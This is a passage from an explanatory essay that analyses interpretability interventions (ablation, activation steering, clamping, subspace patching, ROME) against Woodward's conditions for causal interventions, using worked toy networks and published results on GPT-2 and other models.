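Miller and colleagues then rescored the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of connections between heads but had tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the score was much higher. When they did this at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit separated the two names more sharply than the whole model does. They find this worrying because this version of the test best matches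 the original hypothesis. Ablating with a resampled value instead of the mean lowered the score, although the drop was statistically significant only for whole heads. Ablating at every token position also lowered it, and some combinations of settings gave scores below 0%.

The score also depended on details of the calculation. It rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the mean. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages also gave a substantially higher score than Wang and colleagues' method, which averaged the logit differences before dividing. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit can therefore behave quite unlike the model on many prompts even when the average is near 100%.

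These results bear on Woodward's conditions in different ways. Ablating a connection instead of a head, or one token position instead of all of them, changes which variable X is. The order of averaging changes how the researcher summarises Y. Only the replacement value, including the choice of sentences used to compute the mean, concerns what a given X is set to. The edit is still an intervention on the vectors it overwrites in every case. The researchers were asking different questions and reporting all the answers as "faithfulness".

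Scores for a real model can't show whether one of the settings is mistaken, because nobody knows the true circuit. Miller and colleagues therefore also used tiny transformers whose weights come from compiling a known program. One of these programs outputs, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. The only information the program uses from the connection between the input and one attention head is each token's position. Resampling leaves this information intact because positions are the same in every text, so the circuit can do without the connection. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit needs the connection.

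The program therefore has two correct circuits, one for each kind of ablation, even though anyone can read its code. An earlier study tested three circuit-finding algorithms that used resampling against the circuit that zero ablation gives, and they did not fully recover it. All three scored perfectly against the circuit that resampling gives. Miller and colleagues conclude that a task has no best circuit until someone specifies the ablation. For the task of identifying indirect objects, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it should cover only the choice between names.

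### Looking for the least harmful value

To choose the value, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start by asking how well the model could have performed without the component. They argue that ablation can hurt performance in two ways. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts it in a state that never arose in training. If a researcher resamples a name mover's output on a sentence about Mary and John, and the new output carries "Alice" instead of "Mary", the loss of "Mary" is deletion and the insertion of "Alice" is spoofing.

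To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average of L(M(x with A set to a), M(x))

M(x) is the model's normal prediction on prompt x, A is the component, and L measures how far the edited prediction is from the normal one. Gradient descent, usually started from the mean, gives a*. In the example y = |a − 4|, the best constant is 3 or 5, since either keeps y at 1 on every input.

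They prove that no other method that chooses its replacement independently of the prompt does less damage. If a method draws the replacement at random, its loss is an average over the values it draws, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best of those values. Requiring independence from the prompt closely resembles applying I4, Woodward's independence condition, to the value that the edit writes.

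On the indirect-object task, the damage from optimal ablation for the median head or MLP was 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resampling. Resampling therefore did more damage than mean ablation, even though it inserts only vectors that the head produces on ordinary prompts, which shows that a realistic value can still be misleading. Li and Janson also looked for circuits with 1,000 connections, replacing everything outside them. With optimal constants, the remaining error was 62% lower than with means, 88% lower than with resampled values and 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, which takes each replacement from a version of the same prompt with the relevant information changed, here the names.

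Li and Janson correctly describe optimal ablation as the unique answer to their question, but it is an answer only to that question. If a head writes the same useful vector on every prompt in the task, the optimal constant can be that vector, and the head will appear to do nothing. This result would mislead someone who wants to know what makes the model produce a name at all. The constant can also be a vector that the head never writes on any prompt, because the search considers every possible vector.

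Later work has not given optimal ablation a clear advantage. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared circuits found using counterfactual replacements, means and optimal constants. They scored each circuit by how far its behaviour was from the full model's, so zero is best. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, circuits found with counterfactual replacements scored 0.03, against 0.29 for means, 0.30 for optimal constants and 0.75 for random circuits. However, they also used counterfactual replacements to do the scoring, so the circuits with the best score were tested with the same kind of replacement used to find them. To save computation, they also learned the optimal constants separately from the circuit, whereas Li and Janson learn the two together. In a second test, they used a model trained to contain a known circuit and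 scored the methods on how well they recovered its connections, with higher scores being better. Counterfactual replacements did worst, scoring 0.73 against 0.78 for means and 0.77 for optimal constants. The large gap in GPT-2 small is therefore weak evidence that counterfactual replacement finds better circuits in general.

More recent models show the same sensitivity that Miller and colleagues found. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) builds its circuits by replacing activations with those from a second prompt, then checks some of the circuits using mean activations instead. In that check, on a task about Python documentation strings, the accuracy of circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B fell to 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The choice between ablating heads and ablating connections also remains as important as before. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying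 task in five Pythia models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, rather than only those the search had selected, raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

In other studies the value hardly matters. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined six tasks in five models, including one task on indirect objects. They found that zero-ablating the heads and MLPs in one task's circuit harms other tasks about as much as it harms that task, and their conclusions held when they used means instead. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies off-by-one addition, in which the expected answer is one more than the true sum. It ablates the heads that add the extra one, using zeros, means and values tailored to each problem. All three reduced off-by-one accuracy to 0% and raised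 the rate of true sums to 100%.

If ablations with different replacement values give the same result, that is evidence that the result doesn't depend on one peculiar vector. Such agreement is easiest to get when the effect is all or nothing, and when the claim is about which answer the model gives rather than an exact percentage. A claim that a circuit accounts for 87% of a behaviour is much more likely to change with the replacement value.

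### LayerNorm and the third condition

A common objection to zero ablation is that it isn't a proper intervention in Woodward's sense. On this view, a vector of zeros is so unusual that LayerNorm and softmax respond to it abnormally, which gives the edit a second route to the output. That would violate I3, the no-other-route condition, as the placebo effect does in a drug trial.

A small calculation illustrates the objection. Suppose the residual stream has two entries. Other heads have written 3 into one, and the head under study has written 4 into the other. For simplicity, suppose also that normalisation divides the stream by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5.

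| Head's output | Stream before normalisation | Stream after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 4, unedited | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 0, ablated | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |

Ablating the head raises the other heads' entry from 0.6 to 1, although the edit did not touch those heads. A later component that reads only this entry will behave differently, and this does look like a side effect of the edit.

But this change is an effect of X, as is the shrinking that a large replacement vector causes. The researcher can check this by using the edit to write 4, the value the head would have produced anyway. The stream after normalisation is then (0.6, 0.8) and the model's output doesn't change. In the drug trial, by contrast, handing out a pill raises the patients' expectations even if the pill contains no drug, so the outcome changes while X stays the same. The same argument applies to the softmaxes that set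 attention weights and produce the final probabilities, so I3 holds when X is the head's output vector.

What the objection does successfully undermine is the inference from the ablation to the head's normal role. Suppose the head writes a number close to 4 on every ordinary prompt. The other heads' entry then stays close to 0.6 multiplied by whatever factor their own output dictates, and the head never makes the difference between one answer and another. Yet ablating it might change the answer dramatically by making that entry much larger. The researcher would be right to say that setting the head to zero changes the answer, but wrong to say that the head's job is to choose the answer. (Unusual activations may also open pathways that are idle on ordinary prompts, which creates further trouble for claims about normal function.)

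I3 fails if X is something narrower than the vector, such as the information about which name to output. Zero ablation deletes this information, but it also removes the head's constant contribution and changes how later components scale everything else. Both side effects can change the answer independently of the name, so zero ablation is a fat-handed intervention on the name. Replacing the head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names reduces this problem by preserving the constant part, but doesn't eliminate it, because the average of many name vectors may have an unusual length or direction.

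Overwriting a head's output can't show how the head produces it, so Wang and colleagues use other evidence to support their claim that the name movers copy names. On average, these heads give 59% of their attention to the indirect object, and the more attention they give to a name, the more strongly they write in the direction that raises its logit. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. For all three name movers, that name was among the five tokens with the highest logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

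## Adding a steering vector while the other causes stay in place

Ablating a head cuts its output off from the prompt, whichever value the researcher writes. Steering leaves that connection in place, because it only adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the activation:

h ← h + αv

The network still computes h from the prompt, so the edited activation varies with the prompt exactly as much as before. The edit therefore fails I2, the switch condition.

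In the small network from the discussion of overwriting, a = 2u and y = a + u. Adding 4 to a changes the first equation to a = 2u + 4, so a still depends on u, and y becomes 3u + 4.

| u | y, unedited | y, with 4 added to a | y, with a set to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| 5 | 15 | 19 | 15 |

Raising u from 1 to 5 raises y by 12 in the unedited network, with 8 coming through a and 4 directly. If the researcher adds 4 to a, the same change in u still raises y by 12, because the prompt still has its full effect through a. If she instead sets a to 10, the change in u raises y only by the direct 4.

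Adding the vector meets the other three conditions for the same reasons as overwriting, provided she runs every prompt both with and without the edit.

### Extra income and other soft interventions

Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, represent an intervention as a switch that has no causes of its own and acts directly on X alone. A hard intervention, which they call structural, makes the distribution of X depend only on the switch. A soft one, which they call parametric, changes the distribution of X given its causes, but X remains a function of those causes:

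hard: P(X | causes of X) becomes P(X | I)
soft: P(X | causes of X) becomes P(X | causes of X, I)

Their example is income and health. Socio-economic status affects income and may also affect health in other ways. An experimenter could assign incomes at random, but this would be extremely expensive, and it would be unethical to leave some people with too little to live on. She could instead give people an extra $10,000 a year. Their incomes would still depend on their education, their parents' income and their status, so the intervention is soft. Steering has the same form, with h as the income and αv as the grant.

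After the grants, people of high status still tend to have high incomes, and they may still be healthier for other reasons, so a correlation between income and health doesn't show that income affects health. But the experimenter can compare people who received grants with people who did not, provided that the grants are independent of the other causes. Woodward includes this independence in his description of soft interventions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where the subjects receive random amounts of extra income. Eberhardt and Scheines point out that if X had no effect on Y, the intervention on X would not correlate with Y, even if an unmeasured common cause affected both X and Y. So if the grants correlate with better health, income affects health.

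A soft intervention can also measure the size of an effect. Eberhardt, in *Weak Interventions and Instrumental Variables*, observes that it satisfies the assumptions economists make about an instrumental variable, which is independent of the other influences on Y and related to Y only through X. In the linear case, the calculation is

effect per unit of X = (change in average Y due to I) / (change in average X due to I)

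Suppose the researcher runs the small network on the inputs 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, with and without adding 4 to a. Across the ten runs, y rises by about 1.44 per unit of a, which is hardly better than the 1.5 she would find in unedited runs, because u still affects both a and y. Dividing the change in y by the change in a for the same input gives 4/4 = 1, which is correct.

The ratio is wrong if I4, the independence condition, fails. Suppose she adds 4 only on the inputs 7 and 9 and compares these runs with unedited runs on 1 and 3. Average y then differs by 22 and average a by 16, so she gets a ratio of 1.375. Researchers risk the same error when they compare different prompts using a steering method that adapts its strength to the prompt. As with overwriting, comparing each edited run with an unedited run on the same prompt avoids the error.

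Soft interventions have an advantage when a researcher manipulates several variables at once. If she uses hard interventions to set two variables independently, she overrides any link between them and can't learn whether one affects the other. Eberhardt and Scheines prove that a single experiment with simultaneous soft interventions can recover the whole causal structure among N variables, whereas hard interventions may take log₂(N) + 1 experiments. The result assumes there are no hidden common causes. The soft method also needs more data.

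Whether an edit leaves the other causes in place matters when a researcher edits two layers, even if she can read the network's causal structure from its code. If she steers one position at layer 5 and overwrites the residual stream vector at the same position at layer 10, she erases the effect of the steering on that vector. If she steers at both layers, both changes remain.

### What a steered run can establish

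On any one prompt, adding and overwriting can produce the same run. With u = 1, a is normally 2, so adding 4 has the same result as overwriting a with 6. The change in y is then the effect, in Woodward's sense, of changing a from 2 to 6 on that prompt. This supports Baumgartner and Drouet's view that I2 matters least of the four conditions. If adding v changes the output, the researcher can conclude that h causes the output and that adding this amount of v has this effect on these prompts.

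She can't conclude that the output no longer depends on the original value of h. Suppose a model steered towards politeness answers politely even when the user is rude. The rude prompt still shifts h as far towards rudeness as it did before the edit, but the added vector outweighs that shift. A ruder prompt or a smaller α might reverse the result. She needs a hard intervention to show what the model does when the prompt can't influence h at all.

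At very large strengths, the output may stop depending on the prompt anyway, because of LayerNorm. Suppose two prompts produce the streams (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and normalisation divides each stream by its length. If the researcher adds (0, 10) to both, later components receive approximately (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1). The streams are still as far apart as before, but their normalised versions are only about a tenth as far apart. If she steers every position and keeps increasing α, the later layers eventually receive almost nothing but v, and the output becomes nearly the same for every prompt. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives the limit that a transformer's next-token probabilities approach as α grows. The edit still fails I2 for h at every finite strength, even when the prompt has almost no effect on the output.

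### Adding to a coordinate, removing it and setting it

Claims about steering usually concern one coordinate of h, namely how far h extends in the direction of v. If v has length 1, this coordinate is s = v · h. Researchers edit it in three main ways:

adding: h ← h + αv, so s becomes s + α
removing: h ← h − sv, so s becomes 0
setting: h ← h − sv + cv, so s becomes c

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) gives the formula for removing, which it calls directional ablation and credits to Arditi and colleagues. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for setting, which it calls clamping. Removing is the same as setting with c = 0.

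Suppose that s stands for politeness and is 8 on polite prompts and 4 on rude ones.

| Edit | s on polite prompts | s on rude prompts | I2 for the coordinate | I2 for the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 4 | 12 | 8 | Fails | Fails |
| Remove | 0 | 0 | Holds | Holds only if s is the network's whole record of politeness |
| Set to 8 | 8 | 8 | Holds | Holds only if s is the network's whole record of politeness |

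Adding a steering vector keeps the gap of 4 in s between polite and rude prompts. Removing s or setting it to a fixed value closes the gap. Setting s to 8 shows what happens when every prompt has the normal value for polite ones. Removing s takes it to 0, which is as arbitrary a value here as it is for the output of an attention head. Zero is another 4 below the normal value for rude prompts, so if later components treat s as a simple scale, they will respond as if the prompt were extremely rude, not as if it carried no information about politeness.

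When the variable being intervened on is the concept of politeness, I2 requires that the network's record of politeness stop depending on the prompt. The network might also store politeness in another direction, or at other token positions from which a later head could copy it back. Applying the edit at every layer, as *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* describes, removes what is copied back into the same direction but not a record in a different one. The steering vector v may also carry other differences between the prompts that produced it, so any of these edits may change more than politeness.

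A hard intervention can also be written as an addition, since setting s to 8 is the same as adding 8 − s, an amount that varies with the prompt. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares hard and soft methods, using a score for how closely an activation points along the concept's direction. One method moves every activation the same distance towards the concept, so different tokens end with different scores. Others compute how far to move each activation to reach a chosen score, which makes the score independent of the prompt.

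Another way to edit a coordinate is to multiply it. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, multiplied whole activation vectors by learned numbers and steered models on two simple tasks about as effectively as with added vectors. Doubling h would widen the gap between polite and rude prompts, because s would move from 8 to 16 on polite prompts and from 4 to 8 on rude ones. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, scaled features of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Users moved a slider m between −1 and 1, and the program changed the feature's activation from a to a(1 + m). The intervention is hard at m = −1, where the activation is zero for every image, and soft at every other setting. One hard setting is enough for the slider to satisfy I2.

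These features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. *AbsTopK* (2025) defines clamping for such features as replacing a feature's activation z with a constant c. This is a hard intervention on z, but z is a variable of the tool, not the network. A researcher can make the corresponding change in the network by adding (c − z)d, where d is the feature's direction and has length 1. If s now denotes the coordinate along d, the edit changes it to s + c − z, which is constant only if z and s always change by the same amount. The tool computes z with its own encoder, which may respond to more than s, so the edit can meet I2 for z without meeting it for s.

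### Strength and the quality of the text

The two methods behind most work on steering both add vectors, so both are soft interventions on the residual stream. Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, in which the researcher runs a single pair of contrasting prompts, subtracts one activation from the other, and adds the difference at one token position. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that contrastive activation addition averages the differences over many pairs and adds the result at every position during generation.

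According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues found that contrastive activation addition at strengths of +1 and −1 lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only a couple of percentage points. At large strengths, both GPT-4 and human readers rated the open-ended text as lower in quality.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, tested different edits at several strengths in GPT-2 small, Gemma2-2b, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b. They tried to make each model mention one of ten topics, such as coffee or yoga, in response to 210 open-ended prompts. With steering vectors and linear probes, they added a vector v scaled by the strength α. With sparse autoencoders and two "lens" methods, which translate activations into scores for vocabulary tokens, they set a feature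 to α times the largest feature value on that prompt. They used a relative value because the same constant can have very different effects on different prompts.

This choice makes the setting less clean than clamping to a constant because the written value still depends on the prompt, even though the feature no longer has its usual causes. If the intervention variable is α, I2 fails because α alone does not fix the feature's value. If it is the written value, I2 holds for the feature, but I4 fails in comparisons between different prompts.

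Stronger edits made the models mention the topic more often up to a point, after which the success rate levelled off. Every method produced incoherent repetition at very high strengths. For example, in Gemma2-2b a yoga vector that changed the activation by 0.6 times its original length produced readable sentences about practising yoga. At 1.3 times its length, the text ended in endless repetitions of "initially" and did not mention yoga. One of the lens methods produced a string of "Yoga" at its highest strength. A test that only looks for the word would count this as a success, which is why Bhalla and colleagues also scored coherence. The lens methods reached success rates of about 0.5 and 0.6 while staying within one point of the models' normal coherence, and the other edits did worse. Simply asking the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than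 any edit. (They did not try this with GPT-2 small, which is not trained to follow instructions.)

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, used additive edits in its main tests of sparse autoencoders and clamping in a further comparison. The best strength varied by concept. With clamping, small and large values both made the text express the concept more and follow the instructions less, a trend *AxBench* calls odd. Clamping a very active feature to a small value can be a large change. That might explain why the model followed instructions less well, but not why it expressed the concept more.

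*AxBench* also tried "minimum clamping", which raises a feature to a target value if it is below the target. This is a hard intervention on prompts where the feature starts below the target and does nothing on the others. Minimum clamping had no significant effect on steering performance.

High strengths also cause problems in newer models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added mean-difference vectors at each of layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5-27B, using five strengths, and tested the model on 313 harmful requests. At high strengths the text degenerated severely, and one answer at a strength of 3 began with the same marker four times. Shifts from multiple layers can accumulate in the residual stream, so a strength of 3 here is not comparable to a strength of 3 at a single layer. The paper says its results do not establish a universal best strength.

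### Variation between models and prompts

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, examined up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tested two ways of making a model perform a task without showing it any examples. The eleven tasks included giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. A function vector is the sum of selected heads' average outputs on prompts that contain examples, and the researchers added it to the stream at one layer. A task vector is the activation at one layer on a prompt with examples, and it replaced the activation on the new prompt. Function vectors are therefore soft interventions on the activation, and task vectors are hard ones. (A task vector comes from another prompt, so information about the new word must reach the output by another route.)

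The table compares each steered model's accuracy with the same model's accuracy when given five examples. It gives the percentage of model-task combinations in which steering at the best layer reached a given share of the five-example accuracy.

| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, after a search | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
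| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The search covered the number of heads and a multiplier for the vector, from 0.5 to 64. The multipliers, layers and numbers of heads that worked differed across models and tasks. For example, Mistral-v0.3 7B needed 128 heads, about a tenth of its total, before a function vector helped it name capitals. These figures are also optimistic, because they take the best result over all the settings tried.

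The table can't show whether adding works better than replacing, because the two methods use different vectors and the researchers searched over more settings for function vectors than for task vectors. Post-training also improved the average results of function vectors but worsened those of task vectors. But the failures show that a successful edit in one model is weak evidence that the same edit will work in another.

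A vector's effect can also vary between prompts within a single model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that Tan and colleagues found large differences even on prompts similar to the ones used to produce the vector. The effect was strong on some prompts, absent on others, and reversed on still others. An average effect near zero may therefore come from substantial effects that cancel out, and ruling this out requires checking individual prompts.

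## Patching one direction and reaching the output by another route

A researcher who sets one coordinate of an activation to a constant makes that coordinate independent of the prompt. Subspace patching is the same edit with the value taken from a second prompt. If v is a vector of length 1, the edit is

h ← h_base + vvᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The scalar vᵀ(h_source − h_base) is the difference between the two activations along v. Adding v times this scalar to h_base moves the coordinate along v to its source value and leaves the components orthogonal to v unchanged. To patch several directions at once, the researcher replaces v with a matrix whose columns are orthonormal.

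Patching a single direction is appealing because it might separate concepts that share a vector. If a head's output represents the city along its own direction, patching that direction should change the city but not the country.

### Learning the direction from the output

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds the direction v by training. The researcher writes a simple program for the task, with a variable such as "which of the two names comes first". For each pair of base and source prompts, the program computes the answer that should follow if this variable took its source value and everything else stayed as in the base. The search patches the network along v, compares the network's answer with the program's, and adjusts v by gradient descent to bring the two closer, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests v on new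 pairs and reports the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which the patched network gives the program's answer.

The training signal depends only on the output, so it rewards any direction that produces the right answer when patched, even if the network doesn't use that direction on ordinary prompts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the search can therefore find directions that work through a route the network doesn't normally use.

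### A network with an idle unit

Their simplest example has an input x, three hidden units and one output:

h = (x, 0, x)
y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x. The unit h₁ copies the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. They call h₂ dormant, because it would affect the output if it changed but is 0 on every input. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

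Now take v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and patch from x = 5 into x = 1:

h_base = (1, 0, 1) and h_source = (5, 0, 5)
h_source − h_base = (4, 0, 4)
vᵀ(4, 0, 4) = 4/√2
v × 4/√2 = (2, 2, 0)
patched h = (3, 2, 1)
y = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

The output is what it would have been if x had been 5, although h₃ still holds 1.

| What the researcher patches | Patched h | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
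| h₁ and h₂, each in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching h₁ and h₂ in full doesn't change the output, but patching one direction within the same pair has the full effect. The component along this direction depends only on the sum of the two units, and h₁ makes that sum 4 higher in the source run. The patch splits the increase equally between the units, which pushes h₂ to 2, a value it never takes without patching. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction gives the largest push. The push is proportional to cos α × sin α, where α is the angle between v and the disconnected direction, so it is greatest at 45 degrees.

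Whether the patch meets Woodward's conditions depends on what X is. Suppose X is the value of x as the network normally carries it, including the copies in h₁ and h₃. The patch changes part of X by moving h₁ from 1 to 3, but the output changes only because h₂ changes. Since h₂ is not part of X, the patch fails I3, the no-other-route condition. Resetting h₂ to 0 after the patch confirms this, because h is then (3, 0, 1) and the output returns to 1. If X is h₃ alone, the patch also fails I1, because it leaves h₃ unchanged.

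The case resembles the trial of a useless drug, with h₁ as the drug and h₂ as the patients' expectations. It is harder to detect because the output varies with the patched value. Patching from x = 7 gives an output of 7, and patching from x = 2 gives 2. When an edit changes the output exactly as a hypothesis predicts, as in the Othello experiments, that is usually good evidence that the edit reached the right variable. In this network, the output matches the prediction even though the effect goes through h₂ rather than h₁.

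### Name position in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in how GPT-2 small handles the indirect-object task. The S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, guide the name movers mostly by signalling whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. This signal travels along the residual stream past the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little.

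The MLP still meets the conditions for the effect. It takes the residual stream as input, so its 3,072 neurons reflect the position of the names. Its output matrix W_out maps their activity to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of that activity have no effect on anything later. Activity along other directions could add the position signal to the stream, but it hardly varies with position on ordinary prompts. The residual stream corresponds to h₃.

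They trained one direction in these neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token, and tested them on templates, names, objects and places not used in training. Each patch used two prompts that differed only in the order of the names, so a successful patch would make the model prefer the wrong name. Their main measure is the share of the logit difference that the patch removes. At 100% the two names are equally likely, and above 100% the wrong name is more likely. They also counted how often the wrong name became the model's answer.

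| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that W_out can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The part that W_out maps to zero | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that the name movers' queries can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
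| The remaining part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of this effect disappeared when the patch left out the part of the direction that W_out maps to zero, even though that part has no effect by itself. With 100 directions instead of one, leaving out that part shrank the reduction in logit difference from 62% to 17%. The MLP's output along the direction that the name movers read varied little with name position before the patch and a great deal afterwards.

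The direction in the residual stream behaved differently. Its effect was similar whether Makelov and colleagues patched the direction, the part of it that the name movers can read, or the whole stream. They also calculated, without any training on the output, which direction in the stream would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. The S-inhibition heads were the only components whose output along the learned direction depended on the order of the names. So they could show which components normally write to this direction and which read from it, which a patch judged by the output alone can't show. They recommend searching in the residual stream because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through it, so no signal can bypass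 a patch there the way it can bypass the MLP.

In perhaps their most telling experiment, Makelov and colleagues patched an MLP with random weights. They left the real MLP running to keep the model's text sensible, and added to its output the difference that the patch made in the random MLP's output. They could still train a direction that worked, and it reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction did. Since random weights have learned nothing about names, the existence of such a direction depends on where the layer is in the network, not on what the model's training stored there. They expect to find one in most MLPs that lie between two components exchanging a signal through the residual stream.

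### Patched facts and edited weights

They then tested factual recall in GPT2-XL, a larger model of the same family. They took 40 pairs of facts that the model could recall, such as the cities where the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum stand, and trained a separate direction for each pair in the neurons of an MLP. Patching along the direction often made the model give the other fact's answer. Patching only the part of the direction that affects W_out's output had almost no effect, and neither did patching all the neurons.

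These patches turn out to be close relatives of a well-known method for editing facts. ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, changes the output matrix of one MLP:

W_out ← W_out + abᵀ

After a ROME edit, the MLP adds the vector a to its usual output, in proportion to bᵀh. A patch along v adds the vector W_out v, in proportion to vᵀ(h_source − h_base). Makelov and colleagues prove that for every such patch, there is a ROME-type edit that gives the same MLP output at the patched token. They could also closely imitate real ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 by changing activations along one direction, once they allowed v to have any length. The imitation depended on the disconnected part of v. Without it, every score was below 0.001, on a scale where 0 means the new answer's probability did not change and 1 means it rose to 1.

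This suggests an explanation for a puzzling result by Hase and colleagues (2023), who found that ROME can change a fact by editing a layer where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. An edit can write the new answer into the residual stream from any layer that has a suitable idle direction. Makelov and colleagues don't regard this as a fault in the editing method, since an editor is supposed to alter the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the layer held the fact.

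### The reply from the method's developers

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view the learned directions are discoveries about how the network represents information across many units at once, and a good method should be able to find them. The toy network shows what they mean. Let

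p = (h₁ + h₂)/√2
q = (h₂ − h₁)/√2

so that y = √2p + √2q + h₃. On an ordinary input the three terms are x, −x and x. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 replaces the first of them with the source value x′ and leaves the others alone, so the output is x′ − x + x = x′.

This patch meets all four of Woodward's conditions for an intervention on p, given the usual comparison with an unedited run. It sets p to a chosen value, cuts it off from the base input, and affects y only through p. In ordinary runs p also depends on x, so it is not dormant. The pair h₁ and h₂ has no total effect because the contributions of p and q cancel, as two routes do in Woodward's example with a = −bc. Makelov and colleagues concede most of this. They show in an appendix that one can rotate the toy network's hidden layer so that p becomes the unit that carries the input, with the other two coordinates disconnected and dormant.

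Wu and colleagues also criticize the test that removes the disconnected part. In the toy network, the direction of h₃ splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights map to zero, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output. Patching along h₃ from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 5, but patching with only the second part gives 1.8. The test would therefore reject the direction of h₃, even though it is the only one that both sides accept.

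The 1.8 depends on using (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues patch the whole line that such a part spans, which is equivalent to rescaling the part to length 1. The patched activation is then (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so h₃ passes the test. Wu and colleagues mention this rescaling in a footnote but think it would make the discrepancy worse. However, (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because its readable part lies on the same line. The toy output depends on only one direction, so a patch along that direction always transfers the entire output. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test does not separate good directions from bad ones in this network, though not for the reason they give. They are also right that a large disconnected part does not prove a fault, since ordinary activations vary in disconnected directions too.

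Wu and colleagues also question the size of the effect. They regard an accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and report that their own studies routinely reach much higher values, around 85% in one case. They point out that a large proportional fall in the logit difference may not change any answers. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half of the difference. But GPT-2 small starts far from that borderline. On a prompt with the average difference of about 3.5, removing 46.7% lowers the odds in favour of the right name from 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1. That is a substantial effect for one direction in one component, especially when four heads write the signal together. It is still poor evidence that the MLP represents name position, but Makelov and colleagues themselves argue that the MLP does not represent it.

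The two groups agree that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they reached about 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 but 4% in the MLP's neurons. The signal appeared mainly in the output of the layer's attention heads, where accuracy was about 48%.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. A direction trained on a single pair of facts only has to make the model give one particular answer, so it may work for no other fact. Its success is equally consistent with a program that looks up cities and one that always returns the source answer. Wu and colleagues would require training on many examples and testing on others, as Makelov and colleagues did for name position. The experiment doesn't show what such training would find, but it remains relevant to ROME, which also edits one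 fact at a time.

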